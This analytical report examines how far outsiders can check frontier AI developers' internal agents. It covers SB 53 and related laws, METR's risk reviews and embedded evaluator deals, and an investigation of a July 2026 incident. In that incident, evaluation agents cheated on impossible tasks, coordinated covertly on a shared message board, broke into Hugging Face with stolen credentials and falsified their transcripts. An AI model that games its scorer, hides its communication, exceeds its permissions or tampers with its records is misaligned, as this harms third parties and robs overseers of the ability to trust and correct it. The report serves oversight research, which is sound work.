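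A shorter deadline would have made little difference. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible for the attack. KQED reports that the company announced this one day after it disclosed the escape of its long-running model, which puts the announcement on 21 July. If the attack had been reportable, California's deadline would have been 4 August, and New York's, had its law been in force, about 23 July, both after the announcement. The attack fell outside California's definition of a reportable incident, which New York's RAISE Act copies, though New York's authority can add reporting requirements.

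The EU Code is more likely to cover an attack on another company, because it lists cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that signatories must report within five days. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, and a more capable pre-release model. The case for a duty to report is stronger for the released model.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual third-party audits. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but by August 2026 it wanted the existing law strengthened. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security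 and compromise its confidential information. This would fill a gap in supervision that OpenAI had admitted. But unless lawmakers also changed the definition of an incident, a company could detect such an attack without having to report it to the state.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policies. It argues that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack suggests that the present definition of such incidents does not ensure this. The break-in prompted investigations by several states and would have been useful evidence regardless of the financial loss.

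### Records, redactions and failure rates

SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only information that a developer redacts from the framework and the transparency report it has to publish. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. It must also describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the need for secrecy allows. These rules do not require a company to keep transcripts of ordinary internal runs, or to mark cuts in an incident report that it publishes voluntarily. A lawsuit or subpoena may require the company to preserve records, but some may be gone by then.

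The EU Code comes closest to requiring transcripts. Under Measure 7.3, a model report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, which can be trajectories, from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents the developer from picking the runs that make its model look best. Still, five samples would usually miss a failure that happens in one run out of 100, and the requirement doesn't cover the work that agents do for staff.

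None of the laws requires developers to publish the number of agent runs, the hours worked or the share of runs with a failure. If a company volunteers such figures, SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A claim of "no serious incidents" could break this rule if the company knew of several, but a vague claim that is literally true would be much harder to challenge.

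A developer can also create stricter duties for itself through its framework. If it promises there to keep every internal transcript for two years but deletes them after one, it has failed to comply with the framework and may face a penalty. Regulators can enforce detailed promises like this much more easily than general statements about good record-keeping.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a large frontier developer, at 0.2% of the revenue needed to qualify as one, although several violations could add up. Smaller frontier developers also have to report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 sets fines only for large ones.

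*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and predicts that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53's new whistleblower protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those responsibilities who sees an agent misbehave may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

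In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a low standard, since companies mostly have to adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

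The same month, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office was then investigating sexualised images generated by xAI's chatbot, an issue that has little to do with internal deployment.

Lawmakers have had trouble finding out whether companies follow SB 53. At the August hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), privacy committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OpenAI, Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services were on the agenda. Because the summaries are confidential and no incident report is due from the state until 2027, a company could meet every deadline without leaving any public evidence that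 it had.

The Hugging Face attack led to stronger action through other legal powers, including Alabama's subpoena and California's lawsuit. Members of Congress also demanded records but had had little success by early September, according to Mission Local. California says OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 losses of control but reported only 27 publicly. If that is right, the investigation produced far more information than SB 53 had required OpenAI to make public.

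The gap between the two figures might also be relevant to SB 53's ban on misleading statements. A court would first have to decide whether the public count concerned catastrophic risk, whether it was materially misleading, and whether OpenAI reported it in good faith. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been made public by early December 2026.

### Illinois's audit law and the White House accord

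Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring third-party safety audits from 2028. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the state's SB 315 as the first law in the country to do so. Auditors could help with the problem ARI identified, but only if they can examine internal agents and their records as well as the company's written policies.

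The White House and six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Until the Illinois duty begins, developers in the United States can largely decide which outsiders examine their internal agents, unless an investigator or a court demands the records.

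## Outside reviews of internal agents

METR has published much of the outside work on internal agents, under terms the companies accepted. In 2026 it tested internal models from four companies, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and placed six of its staff inside Anthropic. The strength of its findings depends on what each company let it see.

### What each kind of access can establish

Readers of a published risk report can check whether its argument is coherent, but not whether the company left out inconvenient evidence. Staff can explain how a safeguard works from day to day, but they may be mistaken, and the company may restrict how a reviewer uses their answers. Under terms quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, for example, Apollo Research has agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can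 establish it independently.

A reviewer who sees the unredacted report can judge whether the redactions affect its conclusions. But the company wrote the report and selected the evidence, so a reviewer may also want to test the model directly. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its own software tasks, with access to the model's raw chain of thought. Tests like these show how a model behaves in the evaluator's set-up, which may differ from how it behaves when the developer's staff use it.

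A model's chain of thought can reveal that it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all speculated in writing that they were being tested. The absence of such speculation is weaker evidence that a model has no suspicions, because Apollo expects more capable models to be better at concealing them.

Reviewers need to choose the transcripts themselves to estimate how often agents fail in real work. Evaluators who see an agent's reasoning in their own tests do not necessarily see its reasoning in staff sessions. Standing access lets reviewers learn more, because over several months they can compare what the company does with what its policies require.

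| Access | A claim it can confirm | A claim it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Published report | The conclusion follows from the evidence presented | The company presented all the important evidence |
| Questioning staff | Staff know what a safeguard requires of them | They follow it every time |
| Unredacted report | The redactions do not change the conclusion | The underlying data are accurate |
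| Testing the model | The model will break a certain rule in a test | It has never broken that rule in internal use |
| Reading the chain of thought | The model wrote that it suspected a test | It suspected nothing when it wrote nothing |
| Choosing transcripts | Visible failures are rarer than a stated rate | No failures happened in missing or altered records |
| Standing access | The company paused an agent when its rules required it | Areas closed to the reviewer contain nothing relevant |

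### The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026

METR's first Frontier Risk Report examined the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside an AI company. METR did the work in February and March 2026 and published the report in May. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' chains of thought, and to non-public information, including how the companies used the models internally.

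METR's main conclusion was that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

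The reassuring half of this conclusion depends on the company already investigating. In July, OpenAI took nine days to find evidence that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Those agents began in an evaluation that OpenAI had started, so they were not a rogue deployment at first. But the delay shows that an agent may have days to act before anyone starts the kind of investigation METR had in mind.

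METR organised its evidence around means, motive and opportunity, the same factors that Delaney and colleagues use in their proposed standard for risk reports.

METR assessed the agents' capabilities with six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges. It also asked the companies how they used agents. Where progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting existing software, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. These weaknesses help explain why METR doubted that agents could hide a large operation.

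On motive, METR found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This absence is meaningful because METR had private as well as public reports from the companies, though it would be stronger evidence if METR had drawn its own sample of staff sessions.

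In assessing opportunity, METR concluded that monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. It checked this by testing models without written reasoning on four benchmarks and by studying information about their architecture. But it also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Those statements do not rule out accidents like the one Anthropic disclosed with Claude Mythos Preview. METR also found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

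### Why 44 incidents do not give a failure rate

The report documents 44 incidents of agents cheating, overreaching or otherwise misbehaving, according to Secure AI Now's newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. METR collected them from public documents such as system cards, the companies' private reports, and cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident on scales of overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach was how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox, and deceptiveness was what it did to avoid detection, such as lying or erasing evidence.

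No one can calculate a meaningful rate per run from the 44 incidents. Even the total number of runs at all four companies would not help much, because the 44 include both incidents from METR's deliberately hard challenges and incidents from ordinary staff work.

The count of 44 is also probably incomplete, since Anthropic alone had seen a few dozen significant incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview.

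METR knew the number of runs in its own evaluations, so it could calculate how often agents cheated in them. Those results support the word "routinely" better than the collection of 44 does. The collection does show that serious misbehaviour took various forms in real use as well as in tests, and developers can check their own records for the specific failures it describes.

The companies also had some control over the evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each could then approve which non-public evidence METR used, according to METR's thread as copied in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. If a company refused to approve an incident it had reported privately, the public could not count that incident.

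METR argues that, for misalignment risks, repeating this kind of assessment periodically is much more promising than assessing single models at release. A periodic review can also cover internal models that never go on sale.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR built its own case about the risks in the Frontier Risk Report, but when it reviews one of Anthropic's reports, it examines Anthropic's case. Reviewing takes less work and leaves Anthropic to choose the argument, but it also lets METR say exactly where that argument is weak.

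METR (2025) conducted the first review, of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covered Anthropic's models deployed as of summer 2025. The report put the risk that misaligned models would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR saw drafts with and without redactions, asked for more evidence, and received it in writing and in conversation. Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result. METR considered the redactions justified on balance.

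METR was more critical of the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again shared an unredacted version, which contained five passages missing from the public one. It also provided a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) thought Anthropic generally represented the evidence clearly, but found problems with the reasoning in multiple places. Its main disagreement was about the alignment assessment, a set of tests of whether the model would act against the company's wishes. METR saw a risk that the model's awareness of being tested had made the results less reliable.

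METR published reviews of two versions of this report, one dated 11 February and one it received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version, and promised a new review if the changes materially affected its opinion. Its main disagreement was the same in both reviews. Anthropic probably could not have resolved it by rewriting the report alone, and would have needed tests that the model was less likely to recognise.

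In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. METR again published two versions, the second of which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. Even the second version, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be correct. A member of the public, without METR's access, would have found it harder to judge whether the report supported the conclusion.

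Reviews can also arrive late. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered events up to 15 July, as Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out. He adds that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review but had not used it. METR did review two sections, and METR dates those reviews to 20 October and 5 November, about three and four months after the period covered. By then Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, codenamed Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

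### The November study of Anthropic's research

METR published a separate, much closer investigation on 5 November. For about 11 weeks, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI.

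Access to unreleased models mattered for judging whether progress had accelerated. Zvi's view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* is that the newer internal models rule out the argument that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, though someone looking only at public models could still make it. He also reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration.

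Other evidence in the study was less reliable. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive, but that figure came from informal Slack polls and interviews. People often misjudge how long a task would have taken them without help.

The public could check very little of this. METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot". He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is serious, because a study that warned of dangerous acceleration and also explained how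 to achieve it could make the problem worse. Even so, the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

### The commitments to embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator has standing access inside a developer, so it does not have to negotiate for each document. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to giving independent evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI that day.

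The negotiations that followed were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, METR had used information about a model's architecture to judge whether monitoring was likely to work.

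Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. According to Clubic's French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture after an internal review if the stakes justify it. It is cautious about this because evaluators may also work with other developers.

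Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but also prevents colleagues from checking the team's findings against the evidence.

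OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. It chose four assessors for short projects on specified subjects, and several arrangements depend on further negotiation. The table shows where both companies stood in early December.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Employee-like access; no veto, but narrow redactions |
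| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing, among other work | Early stage; less access and weaker publication rights than METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly act against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redaction |
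| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; a wider study of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying models' internal activity | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment evaluations | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |

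Apollo's assessment is the most relevant to internal agents. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's first-stage access includes behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. To conclude that no model attempted subversion during internal use, Apollo would also need to sample sessions that the monitors passed as harmless.

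At OpenAI, METR comes closer to choosing its own transcripts, because it can sample records from the training run and decide what to search for. But those records come from training rather than from the work agents do for staff. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed.

Zvi welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to Slack, can speak only to certain people, and will not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. That may well be true, because the accord was vaguer than the pledge. Transluce may get broader access in a second project in early 2027, so OpenAI could still move towards what Altman promised.

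### Close access and dependence on the developer

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike large banks, AI companies select their reviewers and negotiate what they may publish, so reviewers who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism.

METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post on the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers could not tell from the post alone whether OpenAI had removed any criticism. Anthropic's October terms are clearly better in this respect, because they limit the company to redactions that METR can dispute in public.

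Reviewers can also depend on developers for money. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it free model access, which it also uses for research and engineering. METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need a developer's fees to survive. Goodfire's independence is less clear. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Zvi thinks its project looks much like contract work, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

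Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators will learn less from interviews if staff are afraid to speak, as Balesni says former colleagues now are.

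METR's record at Anthropic is the best evidence that an outside evaluator can publicly criticize a company and still get access. METR publicly disputed Anthropic's reasoning in March and May, and in October Anthropic gave it more access than it gave any other evaluator. After the November study, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. This is only one evaluator at one company, and Anthropic may value criticism more than most companies do.

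Close access is therefore worth having even on imperfect terms. Without it, the public would not know that METR found Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate, or how far the newest internal models had changed the trend. But a favourable finding needs more scrutiny than a critical one, because the company helped decide where the reviewer looked. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose any limits on access. Readers could then at least see which questions the company had prevented a reviewer from answering.

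## What investigators could verify about the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best test so far of how much outsiders can establish from partial records of internal agents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined transcripts inside OpenAI and published a 91-page report on 26 August. They reconstructed what the agents did in considerable detail but could say much less about why, partly because OpenAI's terms excluded that question.

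### The attack in brief

On 7 July, OpenAI began several large runs of ExploitGym, which tests hacking ability, with tens of thousands of agents. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages in a shared software system. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

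The agents were mainly looking for information about how the evaluation's scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next day, agents extracted data from a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon they were running their own code inside the company's systems. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

OpenAI had dealt with a related problem days earlier, when agents' heavy use of the shared system caused an outage on 4 July. It paused some evaluations, replaced the system with a fresh copy on 6 July and approved a restart on 7 July. By the following afternoon, agents were exchanging messages again.

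### The terms of the investigation

METR and Redwood reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days but invited the investigators back twice, so they spent six days on site in total. The agreement set seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI had deployed them internally or only tested them
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
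- how they reasoned, and how their reasoning changed
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI requested the last question and set the date range as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators saw were from 7 July or later.

The investigators took no payment. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in credits for its models, which they used for most of the reading. The credits covered the investigation's costs more than they benefited the investigators, but they made the work depend on OpenAI's help.

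OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 of these to appear verbatim in the public report, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

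In their redaction summary, the investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions "except where explicitly noted". Readers therefore know where the important cuts are, but the missing material may still matter. One cut concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. The published answer to the first question repeats OpenAI's statement that this was a research model not intended for production, but does not establish whether staff also used it for their own work.

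The investigators could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

The agreement excluded several other subjects:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it
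- whether it was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- the extent of the security breach, and any unrelated targets
- the agents' earlier conduct in training, and their later compromise of OpenAI's own systems
- OpenAI's inquiry and its planned repairs.

These exclusions covered most of the period in which agents misbehaved. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, traced the origins of the breach to 7 May. Agents were still compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

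### From 80 transcripts to about 1,300

On their first visit, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI provided about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the board.

OpenAI had chosen the combined set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domains. This is a sensible way to find out how a break-in happened, but it is poorly suited to finding every agent involved, because an agent that recruited others or organised their work might never have used the search terms.

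On the second visit, the investigators tested how much agent activity was missing from their set of transcripts. They drew 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and found the writers of only three of those 15 in the transcripts. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of agent activity, allowing for some matches that the search had missed.

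The investigators had already proposed a broader dataset on 3 August. They had offered to proceed without it if their report could describe the gap, and OpenAI chose that option because it was faster. After the test showed how large the gap was, OpenAI collected a more complete set and invited them back. The investigators had no power to demand data, but they told OpenAI in their draft that they might have missed important events. The sequence suggests that measuring a gap is a more effective way to get the missing data than only complaining about it, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to provide more.

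For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule to choose transcripts. It searched the ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July for any mention of messages on the main board. The rule resembled one the investigators had proposed, and it did not depend on anyone's view of what an intrusion looks like. OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts this way, 1,074 from the main model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. These partly overlapped with the earlier set, and the two sets together gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts.

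More data and time changed the investigators' findings as well as their figures. They learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. A report published after the first two days would have omitted the falsification, one of the most important facts about its evidence.

### The check on 100 messages

The investigators then repeated their test on the larger set. They drew another 100 random messages, excluding file fragments, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the point where each message was written. Wijk and colleagues report these results.

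| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the writer and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the probable writer, but the transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Found the writer, but a reset had erased that part of the run | 2 |
| Found the probable writer, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found the probable author of an automatic script, but not when it sent the message | 1 |
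| Found no writer | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, but the total in the report's text is 100, so one message probably appears in two rows. This makes little difference to the result.

The investigators concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured "a bit over 90%" of it. The second figure is lower because part of an agent's transcript can be missing even when the agent is in the set. A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty about both figures. With 93 exact matches, the 95% interval for the share captured runs from about 86% to 97%. One message in the sample had an unknown writer, so up to 4.7% of all messages could have come from agents outside the set, at 95% confidence. The sample therefore supports "over 95%" fairly well, but "well over 95%" is only a best estimate.

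The check also can't identify agents that attacked Hugging Face without posting on the main board, because the sample came from that board. Agents had other channels, including outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the shared system. The investigators found this estimate consistent with what they saw but did not examine it carefully.

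The sample also could not include messages that agents had deleted before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted the board, so they could probably have altered it. The investigators found only failed attempts to delete or edit messages and thought a significant change was unlikely, but they had no transcripts from the days when agents could have altered the board most easily.

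### Missing segments, reconstructed times and false entries

Many of the gaps in the transcripts came from resets of the agents' computing environments. A reset erased the most recent part of the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent wrote that it had found messages of its own that it didn't remember sending.

The investigators estimated by a separate method that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Their first calculation gave 7.5%, which they considered too high. OpenAI redacted their reasons, so outsiders can't judge the correction.

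In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Fortune asks why OpenAI did not preserve about 10% of the logs, but this overstates the evidence. The investigators estimated how much message-board activity was missing from their transcripts, and resets account for part of the gap. Some transcripts also ended early, and the investigators did not know how many.

A clearer loss of evidence came on 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the shared system. The company says this erased all the earlier messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date, in which an agent gained administrator access and found an earlier message board. For the ten days up to 6 July, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

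The investigators also do not know why a large share of the agents, including the most important organisers, stopped at once at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. They think an outside process probably ended the runs, but they do not know what it was. This matters because activity had already fallen sharply before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Luck may have limited the damage if the runs hit a technical fault, but if a person stopped them, somebody may have noticed a problem before Hugging Face reported one.

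The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times within the available time and computing power. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours.

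The estimated times are accurate enough to establish the order of events over several days. They are less reliable for deciding which of two agents acted first when few nearby times are known, and the test mostly covered periods with many known times. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates matched them to within a few minutes.

False entries are a more serious problem than imprecise times. At least 96 transcripts, or 7%, contain falsified tool calls. At least 30 agents had falsified tool calls by the end of 9 July, about a day after the main board began. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

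The investigators argue that agents would have had to advance well beyond these small tests to tamper on a large scale and erase the evidence. If agents had done this, the investigators would expect to have seen some intermediate attempts. This is reasonable, particularly because agents discussed their methods openly on the board. But it assumes that the search would have noticed those attempts, and the same search had missed simpler cases.

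### The model that read the transcripts

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A person reading at an ordinary speed would need roughly 150 hours to finish a three-million-token transcript, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack.

These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and three people could check only part of it.

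They could also be too lenient. Semafor describes a case in which an attacking agent used stolen credentials and a misleading description to submit malicious code to Hugging Face. Sol's summary did not make clear that the code was malicious. A second Sol agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which referred to the agents' own message board.

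The investigators found no case in which Sol lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed a lie. In July, Sol agents had cooperated with other agents on work they knew was unauthorised, and reading about that cooperation might have encouraged more of it.

Sol's role also affects some of the main figures, including the estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack, which comes from Sol's classification of the transcripts. Sol accounted for about 10% of the transcripts that mention the board but only about 5% of the attackers. If both figures are right, roughly 35 of 122 Sol agents joined the attack, compared with about 665 of 1,074 agents running the main model. Sol agents may have been more reluctant to join or active at different times, or Sol may have classified their transcripts more leniently. Having people or another company's model reread a random sample of the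 transcripts would help to decide between these explanations.

The investigators ran twelve searches across the full set for behaviour such as deceiving people or helping other agents. They did not have time to read much of the final analysis from three of these searches, including the one for ways agents evaded automated security checks.

### What the records confirmed

The table sorts the main findings by the evidence behind them.

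| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files | Copy of the main board | Confirmed from records |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Transcripts, as classified by Sol | Confirmed in outline; the number is approximate |
| Agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked | Chains of thought and messages | Confirmed from records |
| Agents falsified parts of some transcripts | At least 96 cases | Confirmed from records, as a minimum |
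| Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July | Transcripts and Hugging Face's own account | Confirmed by two separate sources |
| OpenAI gave the investigators unredacted transcripts | OpenAI's statement; no visible sign of cuts | OpenAI's word |
| No critical steps were missing between 26 June and 6 July | OpenAI's statement | OpenAI's word |
| OpenAI did not intend the main model for production | OpenAI's statement | OpenAI's word |
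| Agents never created Hugging Face accounts | OpenAI says it has not observed this | OpenAI's word |
| Training made the main model behave this way | No access to the model or its training | Not testable |
| The agents would have gone further in other circumstances | No access to the main model | Not testable |
| No agent hid large-scale tampering | Successful tampering might leave no trace | Not testable |
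| OpenAI's repairs will prevent another attack | Outside the agreed scope | Not testable |

Even the findings confirmed from records depend to some extent on OpenAI, because it supplied nearly all the data. But the message board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, and the investigators could match 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them. To invent or alter events, OpenAI would have had to change both records consistently, though it could have left out a subject altogether much more easily.

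The records also allowed a few strong negative findings, including that agents did not commonly consider alerting a person to the cheating or the attack. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered it, none of which went on to do so. Sol may have missed others, but the search should have found many more if such cases had been common.

The explanation of ExploitGym's role is more tentative. Wijk and colleagues give a plausible sequence in which impossible tasks led agents to cheat, looking for ways to cheat led them to the shared system, and believing that the scorer was strict gave them a reason to continue. This fits what the agents wrote, but the investigators could not run the main model on solvable tasks to see whether it behaved better, so they could not measure how much each factor contributed.

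### Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's own report

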